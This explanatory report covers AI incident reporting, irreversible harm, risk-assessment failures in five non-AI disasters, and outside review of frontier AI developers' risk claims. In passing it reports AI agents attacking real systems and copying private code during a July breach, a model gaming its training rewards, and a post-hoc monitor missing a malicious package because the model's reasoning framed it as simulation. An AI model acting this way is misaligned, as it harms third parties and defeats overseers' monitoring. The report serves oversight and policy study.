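The law sets deadlines for reporting incidents, but not for containing them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main reporting deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a general limit of 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

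Reporting deadlines under SB 53 and the EU Code run from when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that takes three months to notice one can still report it on time. Tight deadlines also produce provisional accounts. Anthropic published its first account six days after identifying the incidents, and suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September the company withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what the model wrote. An early report is still useful if regulators treat it as provisional, because victims can change their passwords weeks before anyone fully understands the cause.

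Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when prevention fails. He proposes a registry modelled partly on the risk register. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority could then spot gaps and conflicts in the plans before a crisis.

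The Hugging Face breach shows why a shared plan might help. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected its data. The two companies discovered only on 20 July that they were investigating the same incident. A standing agreement to exchange technical evidence after any attack by AI agents might have saved some of those three days. But companies have reasons to resist such an agreement. Mengesha notes that firm commitments reduce their freedom to adapt under competitive pressure, and that vagueness strengthens their bargaining position with regulators and competitors.

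There is little published evidence that developers rehearse their plans. In October 2024, Anthropic promised in an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to run exercises for incidents such as an attack on its model weights, but outsiders cannot learn from that promise how long a response takes. The companies have disclosed more about tests of their software. After the July incidents, OpenAI replayed some of its agents' actions through the automatic reviewer from its products and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of them. Anthropic did the same with its new monitors. Those that block actions in real time reliably caught the dangerous behaviour, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the test as only a simulation.

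Such replays help developers estimate how soon they would detect a similar incident. They do not test whether an executive would withdraw a profitable model on incomplete evidence, or how long that decision would take. A tabletop exercise could test both, and a developer could publish the decision times without helping attackers.

### Harm with no state to return to

A recovery time objective applies only if there is a working state to restore. After the July breach, only part of the earlier state could be restored. OpenAI rebuilt the systems that its agents had taken over, and Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials. But the agents had also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and the company cannot be certain that nobody else has a copy, whatever it repairs.

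The worst harms that frontier safety frameworks describe are irreversible. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can switch off its own copy but not theirs. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone may have downloaded them before it learns of a danger, which is why O'Brien, Ee and Williams excluded openly released models from their proposals. If someone uses a model's advice to start a pandemic, withdrawing the model does not slow the disease. If people permanently lose control of an AI system, they may be unable to carry out any plan that depends on switching it off.

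Ordinary harm builds up gradually, so a faster response reduces it. If an outage costs $1 million an hour, ending it five hours sooner saves $5 million. Irreversible harm can be prevented only before a certain point. At the invented developer, a thief needs 27 minutes to copy the weights. Staff can prevent a complete theft by cutting the connection after 26 minutes, but after 28 minutes they are too late, and further delay makes little difference. The developer still needs a time limit for its response, but that limit has to be shorter than 27 minutes.

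Most of the protection therefore has to come from prevention and from early stopping points, where a developer must pause and check its evidence before taking a step it cannot reverse. During training, the developer can still go back, because it saves copies of the model along the way. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training rewards. It discarded three days of training, resumed from an earlier copy and changed the tasks so the model would not learn the behaviour again. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

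A company that plans to publish a model's weights could give itself another chance to stop by first offering the model only through its own servers. Suppose each three months of public use would reveal half of the remaining serious dangers. After six months, the company would have found 75% of them while it could still withdraw the model. Researchers and businesses that need their own copy would have to wait those six months, and the remaining 25% of the dangers would become permanent on release.

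Prevention is not reliable enough to be the only defence. If developers take 100 irreversible steps and each is 99% safe, the chance that all of them go well is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Mengesha accepts that prevention is still the best investment against existential risk, but thinks additional effort may now achieve more in preparing for failure. Zhang and colleagues put prevention first, comparing it to fire-resistant buildings and response to the fire escape.

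After an irreversible event, limiting the harm is mostly up to organizations other than the developer. Health agencies would have to contain an outbreak, and software companies would have to fix the flaws that a stolen model could exploit. They can start only when they know what has happened, and the developer may be the first to find out.

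## Why did disasters follow after risks had been registered and audited?

Disasters followed because people planned for the wrong event, trusted weak evidence, changed how they measured a risk or left a known weakness in place. In each of the five cases below, the organisation had documents that seemed to show the danger was small or under control. Most of the organisations also had some assurance, meaning that someone other than the risk's owner had checked claims about risks and safeguards.

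### A pandemic plan for the wrong disease

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British officials consistently rated pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. In 2018 they told a new health secretary that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance of happening each year and could kill 750,000 people in a "reasonable worst case", and that the government had contingency plans. A 3% yearly chance amounts to about 46% over twenty years (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46), so officials had not dismissed pandemics as unlikely.

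The mistake was in the scenarios behind the rating. In *Module 1 report*, the first from the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, Hallett (2024) found that officials had prepared only two scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 edition of the assessment, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, while any other new disease would make about 2,000 people ill and kill about 200. Officials based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had called such an outbreak probable, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The small number in the assessment therefore did not come from the committee.

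The virus that causes Covid-19 is closely related to the SARS virus. By January 2023 it had killed about 211,000 people in the UK, according to a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2023). That was more than a thousand times the number of deaths in the 2019 scenario.

Officials assumed that the influenza scenario could represent every kind of pandemic. But it described a disease that spread unchecked, so they planned to cope with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to stopping infection. The smaller scenario assumed that health workers would trace patients' contacts, but only in an outbreak of a few thousand cases. Planning for either scenario therefore didn't require a system that could test and trace millions of people.

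Outsiders mostly added to the UK government's confidence. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for epidemics, ranked the UK second in the world. No outside body reviewed the method behind the national risk assessment until 2021. Inside the government, however, Mark Walport, then chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that officials were inconsistent in using the assessment to make decisions about prevention. He raised the problem twice more in 2014.

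The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes two exercises held in 2016 that also exposed weaknesses. After Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic, the country's preparedness was judged "currently not sufficient" for a severe one. Exercise Alice, which simulated a large outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, revealed a need for clearer rules on quarantine and better instructions on protective equipment. One participant in Cygnus told the committee that the government, busy with Brexit, lacked the will to act on the lessons.

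In the assessments from 2008 to 2019, officials also wrote repeatedly that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Anyone could have checked this by asking to see the plan. When Hallett asked for it, the government did not produce one, so she was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that compiled the assessments, told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepts that no government can foresee every emergency, but argues that SARS and MERS had made a large coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. Hammond's argument is a strong reason not to develop dozens of scenarios, but a weaker reason not to add one in which a disease other than influenza spreads as widely as influenza does.

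### Would a different national scoring method have helped?

The Lords committee criticised the whole method of the national risk assessment, which plots each event's likelihood over the next two years against its impact. It found that estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, that the process is biased against rare but severe risks, and that the results may create "a false sense of confidence". The two-year period contributes to the bias. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 2% chance of happening within two years and a 26% chance within thirty. Thirty years is a more relevant period for deciding whether to build a flood barrier.

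John Beddington, another former chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the impact score had little meaning because it averaged several kinds of harm. For example, a disaster that scores 5 for deaths and 1 for each of four other harms averages 1.8, so it ranks below an event that scores 2 for everything, even if the disaster would kill thousands more people.

These criticisms are reasonable, but they do not explain the failure over Covid-19. In the 2017 public risk register, officials rated both influenza and other new diseases four out of five for likelihood. They underestimated the impact of the other new diseases, allowing for "up to 100 fatalities". Paying less attention to likelihood would not have changed that estimate.

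*Building resilience*, which sets out the lessons from the UK Royal Academy of Engineering's external review in 2021, recommends a range of scenarios for each risk. This would have addressed the error more directly, if at least one scenario described a non-influenza pandemic.

The academy also sketches a more radical scheme, which largely replaces likelihood with preparedness. Planners would first work out each scenario's possible consequences, including those that many disasters share, such as power cuts or displaced people. They would then assess how well the country could prevent, reduce and recover from those consequences, and give priority to risks with high impact and low preparedness. Likelihood would remain a secondary consideration, especially for common natural hazards with good records. The academy tried the scheme on a flooding scenario.

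Like a business impact analysis, this scheme starts from consequences. It also rewards progress, because a risk moves across the chart as preparations improve. But people can misjudge preparedness as badly as likelihood. The academy suggests the Global Health Security Index as one model for scoring preparedness. Officials using that index in 2019 would have placed pandemics among the risks the UK was best prepared for. The academy wants evidence and outside challenge to support the scores, and the scheme would depend heavily on both.

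The UK government has adopted some of these ideas. Ministers agreed with the spirit of the Lords report in *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). Hallett welcomed the more general pandemic scenarios in the 2022 assessment but found no sign that it dealt with how one emergency can set off another. The government has since said that it has brought more external challenge into the process.

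### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems, a defence company, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, during a review between 2001 and 2004. QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led the official review, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

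Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. People who assumed this treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems handed over its work with more than 40% of the hazards still open and 30% unclassified. QinetiQ approved the work without properly checking it.

Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but it could not replace an analysis of the hazards. Fuel probably leaked onto a very hot air duct, a hazard that could cause no harm for decades until a leak happened in the wrong place. A service record is also weaker evidence when an aircraft is ageing and crews are using it in new ways. A safety case should identify such hazards before they cause an accident, so the people writing it have to look for reasons why the aircraft might be unsafe.

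In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, a statement on the government's response, welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent authority for military airworthiness. In his review, he also attacked "paper safety", the production of impressive documents that change little in practice. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists qualities he wanted in a safety case, such as being short, easy to understand and "home-grown". An organisation that writes its own case is more likely to notice when the argument does not match the equipment.

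### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard was a German payments company in the country's main stock index. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, audited it for nearly ten years. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reports that EY gave the company unqualified opinions, meaning it approved the accounts without reservation. In June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that half its revenue and €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist, and it became insolvent.

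According to Fortune (2020), Wirecard claimed that the cash had been at OCBC Bank in Singapore and had moved to the Philippines in 2019. EY said it had seen statements for the Philippine accounts. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee who supposedly looked after the money had ever held an escrow account there. BTW Media reports that on 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY could not obtain enough evidence for the money and that there were signs of spurious confirmations.

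An auditor learns little from a bank statement that comes through the company or its trustee, because anyone willing to invent the money could also forge the statement. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the cash is missing. An honest company can always produce a statement, and a fraudulent one can produce a convincing forgery 95% of the time. Seeing a statement should lower the auditor's estimate only to about 1.9%. If the auditor instead contacts the bank independently, and a fraudulent company could fake the reply only 5% of the time, a satisfactory reply lowers the estimate to about 0.1%.

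Germany's audit watchdog, Apas, found that EY had breached its professional duty in its audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reports that the watchdog fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new public-interest audit clients for two years. Apas did not decide whether EY had acted deliberately or negligently. EY did not challenge the decision in court but said, according to PYMNTS, that this did not mean it agreed with the findings.

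### What a financial audit attests

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly, in all material respects, under a particular set of accounting rules. An error is material if it is large enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, because auditors test only samples and skilled fraudsters can deceive them.

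An audit should settle whether a company has €1.9 billion in the bank. The auditor's opinion mostly does not cover whether the company has a sensible strategy or manages its risks well. Auditors must consider whether there is serious doubt that the company can keep operating, usually over the next year, but a clean opinion does not guarantee that it will. In the United States, auditors of large listed companies also assess controls over financial reporting. These controls help to keep the accounts accurate, but a bank can still make a dangerous investment and record it correctly.

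Silicon Valley Bank was a Californian bank that served technology companies. Its auditor, KPMG, signed a clean audit opinion on 24 February 2023, and regulators closed the bank two weeks later, on 10 March.

The bank had taken in a large volume of deposits while interest rates were low and had invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year and cost $100 is worth about $76 to a buyer who can get 4.5% elsewhere. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at roughly their cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, as long as it discloses their market value in the notes. At the end of 2022, the market value of these bonds was about $15 billion below the recorded amount. The bank's equity, the amount left for shareholders after paying its debts, was about $16 billion.

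Anyone who read the notes could have seen that selling the bonds would wipe out nearly all the equity. KPMG's opinion on the figures could therefore be correct even though the bank was in serious danger. The bank could have waited for the bonds to mature if its customers had left their money in place, so it is harder to judge whether KPMG should have expressed doubt about the bank's survival before customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March.

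### How Silicon Valley Bank reduced its measured risk

Silicon Valley Bank's own risk measures had shown problems before the run. The Federal Reserve, its supervisor, found that the bank had failed its internal liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could pay its customers in a crisis. The bank had no workable plan for raising cash in a crisis and had removed hedges, the contracts that would have protected it against rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that the bank had changed its assumptions about both liquidity and interest-rate risk so that the risks looked smaller, without fully dealing with them, as reported in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

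One such change concerned how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. Cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, because borrowing the same money elsewhere would cost more, and the gain grows with the time the deposits stay. An invented bank with $100 billion of bonds and $100 billion of deposits shows the effect:

| | Deposits stay 2 years | Deposits stay 4 years |
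|---|---|---|
| Loss on bonds if rates rise by one point | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Gain on deposits | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Net loss | $3 billion | $1 billion |

If the bank's limit is a net loss of $2 billion, the longer assumption brings the bank back within the limit even though it has sold no bonds. The assumption was also least reliable when it mattered most. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank's customers were concentrated and that much of its deposit base was uninsured. Uninsured customers who knew one another had strong reason to withdraw their money at the same time.

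New information can justify changing an assumption, even when the change lowers the measured risk. Reviewers can ask for the results under the old and new assumptions and for the evidence supporting the change. They can also check whether staff adopt changes that raise the measured risk as quickly as those that lower it.

Supervisors noticed some of the bank's problems, but their ratings hardly reflected them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly observing weak risk management, and rated its liquidity strong.

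### The fire that closed Heathrow

At 23:21 on 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. By morning, 71,655 customers had lost power and Heathrow Airport had decided to close.

The transformer's owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, had known of a defect for more than six years. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found that oil samples from July 2018 had shown high moisture in one of the transformer's bushings, the insulated connections that carry current into it. Under the company's guidance, such a reading indicated "an imminent fault" and meant the bushing should be replaced. Staff recorded the reading in the company's system but did not take the required action, and none of the company's controls caught the omission.

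The routine indicators looked good. The company had given the transformer an end-of-life score of 12.7 out of 100, where 100 means due for replacement, but the score left out bushings because engineers can replace them separately. The company postponed basic maintenance several times, partly because of more urgent work elsewhere and faults in other equipment. In the meantime, it surveyed the transformer every three months with methods that could not detect moisture, though they might have revealed some of its effects. The last survey, in December 2024, raised no concerns, and the next was due three days after the fire. In May 2025, 87% of the company's transformers were within their normal maintenance cycle, above its target of 85%.

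The substation also had a spare transformer, which took over immediately, as designed, when the first one failed. But it was connected to the same circuit as the remaining transformer, which stood next to the fire. When fire damage triggered that transformer's protection systems 28 minutes later, both transformers switched off. National Grid had assessed the site's risks through several separate processes, so nobody had a combined picture of how one fire could disable all three transformers.

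Heathrow's managers knew that losing any one of the airport's three independent electricity supply points would stop operations until engineers had reconfigured the internal network, which they expected to take 10 to 12 hours. They accepted this risk because they thought such a loss was unlikely. When one failed, the airport closed for 18 hours, according to Business Travel News Europe's *Heathrow made right decisions in response to power outage review finds*, and airlines cancelled more than 1,000 flights.

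Heathrow already knew most of what an impact analysis would have shown. It lacked a sound estimate of likelihood because that depended partly on the condition of equipment owned by National Grid. National Grid had the best evidence on likelihood, but it told NESO that it had not known how losing a supply point would affect the airport.

Suppose a closure costs everyone affected £80 million. If it happens once a century, the expected cost is £0.8 million a year, and an expensive rebuild of the airport's network would be hard to justify. If a faulty transformer raises the chance to one in five each year, the expected cost is £16 million a year. Replacing the transformer's bushing would then be by far the cheapest remedy, but only National Grid could do it.

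Heathrow commissioned its own inquiry, led by Ruth Kelly, a former transport secretary who was then a non-executive director of the airport. The Kelly Review found that the airport had made the right decisions on the night and that other choices would not have changed the outcome much. It attributed the airport's vulnerability to 75 years of piecemeal development and found "no immediate fix", as quoted in Travel Weekly's *Heathrow vindicated over shutdown for now*. According to The Independent, a campaign group representing airlines complained that the review let Heathrow judge itself by its own standards and overlooked years of poor contingency planning. Both views can be right, since managers can respond well to a crisis that earlier investment might have shortened.

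Cedrec's *Heathrow substation fire blamed on preventable safety failures* (2025) reports that the energy regulator, Ofgem, has opened a separate formal investigation into whether National Grid met its safety obligations.

### Five failure mechanisms

Each case illustrates one mechanism especially clearly, and each mechanism suggests a check that might have exposed it.

| Mechanism | Clearest case | A check that might expose it |
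|---|---|---|
| Wrong scenario | UK pandemic planning | Change the scenario's type and size, and see whether the plan still works |
| Conclusion before evidence | Nimrod XV230 | Pay someone to argue that the system is unsafe, and count the hazards still open |
| Unverified evidence | Wirecard | Obtain the evidence directly from its source |
| Limits moved | Silicon Valley Bank | Recalculate the latest results using the old assumptions |
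| Dependency accepted | Heathrow | Tell the supplier what a failure would cause, and ask about the condition of its equipment |

Most of the cases involved more than one mechanism. The SARS plan that nobody could produce was unverified evidence, like Wirecard's bank statements. Silicon Valley Bank accepted its dependence on a small group of similar customers. The same mechanisms can affect an AI developer. Anthropic left its contractors' platforms out of its February 2026 report, which is close to the first mechanism.

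The pandemic exercise, the oil sample and the bank's stress tests had all revealed weaknesses beforehand, and a Northern Irish health department register had listed inadequate emergency planning as a risk before Covid-19. More audits would have helped less than a rule that every serious finding stays open, with a named owner and a deadline, until someone independent confirms the repair. NESO recommends something similar, with regular reviews of outstanding problems.

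Under this rule, an organisation with more findings than it can fix would still have to choose between them. Northern Ireland's health department told the Covid-19 Inquiry that it lacked the resources to act on its warning, and National Grid delayed maintenance partly to deal with higher risks. But the organisation would have to make that choice openly, whereas at North Hyde nobody decided to leave the bushing in place.

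### Why successful audits are hard to see

These cases cannot show how often assurance fails, because public inquiries study disasters. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each have a serious hidden weakness, and that audits lead 900 of them to repair it. The other 100 suffer disasters. Inquiries into those 100 will all find that the audits failed, even though audits worked in 90% of cases. The successes leave little record beyond a repair order or corrected accounts.

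Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An engineer in 2018 had many other readings and jobs to deal with and did not know, as an investigator in 2025 did, which oil sample would matter. Still, the company's guidance left little doubt about what to do with that sample.

Some checks worked even in these cases. KPMG carried out a special investigation of Wirecard and, according to Fortune, reported that it could not confirm the missing money had ever existed. EY itself finally refused to accept the evidence for the money. These checks ended the deception, though too late for Wirecard's investors.

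Better evidence comes from experiments that choose at random whom to check. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces selected at random for inspection with similar ones that were not selected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. When the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points.

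Both studies measured checks by outsiders that had consequences. The Californian inspectors could issue fines, and the Indonesian auditors reported their findings to the villagers. Both also dealt with harms common enough to count. A comparable experiment on air disasters or bank failures would have to follow a very large number of organisations for decades, so the case for auditing rare catastrophes rests partly on the assumption that checks that reduce everyday injuries and theft also make catastrophes less likely.

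## Can outside reviewers check a developer's risk claims?

Outside reviewers can find weak arguments and test models, but they mostly see only what a developer chooses to show them. They usually need an invitation, unlike Californian safety inspectors, who have a legal right to enter a workplace. They also have to take some of the company's evidence on trust. Even so, METR found in a review published in May 2026 that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about one catastrophic risk, although METR believed the conclusion was correct.

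### Four kinds of checking

People use "audit" for several different kinds of checks. Internal auditors report to a company's board and check whether its safeguards and decisions work as its managers believe. A procedural reviewer checks whether the company followed its own rules. Someone who reviews the company's argument checks whether the evidence supports its conclusion about risk. An independent tester tests the model or its safeguards without relying on the company's results.

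Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on certain contractor platforms, and whether a review could have caught this depends on the type of review. An internal auditor might have compared traffic through the models with traffic through the filters. A procedural reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic published its February report on time and found nothing wrong. Someone reviewing the argument could have asked whether the report covered every route to a model. A tester with a contractor's account could have sent dangerous requests and noticed that no filter responded.

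The table below shows which checks current rules require. The EU entries come from the Code of Practice, and the Anthropic entries come from the company's own policy.

| Check | Question | Current requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Do safeguards and decisions work as managers believe? | EU: someone must assess how the company manages systemic risk, and the board must receive the results |
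| Review of procedure | Did the company follow its own rules? | Anthropic: about once a year |
| Review of the argument | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Anthropic: in a narrow set of cases, or when its trust asks |
| Independent testing | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | EU: qualified outsiders must test models, with exceptions |

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Code lets each company decide who carries out the internal assessment. A company therefore does not need an audit department. It can also skip outside testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and finds no qualified tester. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors, but not to hire any. Neither the Code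 nor SB 53 requires an outsider to judge a developer's overall case that its risks are acceptable.

### When Anthropic must accept an external review

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted in its public version that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, while the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are significant.

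In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review in other cases and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust did not use this power for the August report, and thezvi urged it to do so next time.

The policy sets fairly strict limits on conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have a relative, romantic partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic should not choose a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with AI developers, though a firm that earns most of its income from them might still qualify.

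Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive has already approved it. A critical review could change Anthropic's next decision but does not delay the current one. Anthropic says it will try to move reviews earlier and may later require this.

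About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might confirm that a Risk Report came out within six months and that at least 200 employees received an unredacted copy, without checking whether the report's ratings were right. Such a review can still catch lapses like the late tests Anthropic found in its own 2024 review.

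### METR's review of the automated-research claim

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates scientific research as "very low". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was below the threshold for a compulsory review, but METR examined this part of the report by agreement.

METR had reviewed two earlier Anthropic risk assessments, one in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and another in March (METR, 2026). Anthropic shared an unredacted report both times. After the pilot, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

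For the May review, Anthropic gave a small METR team an internal critique of the report, some results from its monitoring of the pace of AI research, the questions from a staff survey, and details of how it followed up on the answers. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reconstructs Anthropic's argument that the risk is very low. In this reconstruction, Anthropic treats AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it understands AI research best. It reasons that if Opus 4.6 cannot easily replace even an entry-level AI researcher, the model is far from automating any field of research.

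Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to show how close Opus 4.6 was to that level, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have chosen that answer, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

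At first, five of the 16 people surveyed did not choose the sceptical answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more sceptical on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also objected that Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. The survey could also have influenced people's answers by introducing the key question as one about abilities "we don't expect to see".

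METR also doubted that employees can judge such matters accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The trial shows how unreliable the impressions of Anthropic's staff might be, though it does not suggest that they underrated Opus 4.6, because the programmers' mistake would lead people to overrate a model.

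Two further objections concern the argument itself. The first is that a model could speed up AI research dramatically without fully automating it, for instance by running and analysing every experiment while people chose only the overall direction. This became more pressing in August, when Anthropic reported signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating, according to Axios. METR also wanted an explicit reason to believe that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before other fields, such as weapons research.

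METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. A reviewer advising on the release beforehand could not have used the evidence from public use.

METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections in response. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also omitted the word "modest" when describing the software improvements, which slightly overstated the result. METR wrote a second version of its review that assumed these corrections. Both versions include METR's objections to the survey's design and the wider argument.

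Because the process was a pilot, Anthropic had a general veto over publication as well as the right to remove sensitive information. It removed nothing, and it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

The review was also slow compared with AI development. METR started on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions 52 days later, on 27 April. By then, Anthropic had assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover.

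### What internal auditors could add

Internal auditors could examine evidence that a developer would hesitate to show outsiders, and could keep monitoring the developer between reviews. Gomez and colleagues propose that internal auditors check three levels of a company: its models, the systems around them (such as access controls and incident response), and its governance, including who can approve a release. In December 2025, the researchers found little evidence that existing checks at frontier developers went beyond particular technical claims to cover governance and compliance with safety frameworks.

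An audit that checks only one level, such as governance or systems, can mislead. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident policies, but it left known security flaws unrepaired and attackers used them. An auditor who looked only at governance could have approved the documents and missed the flaws. Checking only a company's systems could show whether it would detect misuse, but not how dangerous its model was.

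Findings about models become outdated fastest, because new models and new ways around their safeguards appear often. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at about 110 days, which would allow three major releases between annual audits. They suggest annual audits for governance, more frequent ones for the riskiest and fastest-changing areas, and automated checks for things like logging. After an incident, auditors could do a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

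They see most promise in a mixed team, led by the company's chief audit executive and supported by outside specialists. The executive could inspect the most sensitive material, such as security arrangements for model weights, and give the specialists only the information they need. Under the proposal, auditors who cannot see technical evidence would state openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

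Gomez and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Wider access creates more opportunities for leaks, frequent audits take safety staff away from their work, and outsiders may doubt that an in-house team can assess its own company impartially. Automated audit tools need auditing too, which could lead to an endless series of audits. Their case for internal audit is based on practice in other industries, not on a trial at an AI developer. Companies rarely publish internal audits, so these could reassure a board without giving the public anything to check.

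### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The headline of Duball's article calls the commitments "morally binding" (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and the article calls the American approach self-regulatory.

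The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration's AI task force met the six companies in early December and set deadlines. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have also set January dates for board reviews.

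The companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards for their controls are due, so it will be hard to know what skills to look for. An accounting firm could confirm that a safety team exists and that the board receives its reports, but few accountants could judge whether a model might help someone make a weapon. If the companies want one auditor to do both, they may struggle to find a suitable firm within four weeks.

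Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is reasonable because the six companies are hiring the people who will check them, as Wirecard did. However, Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from strict rules about who may do this work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said its investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

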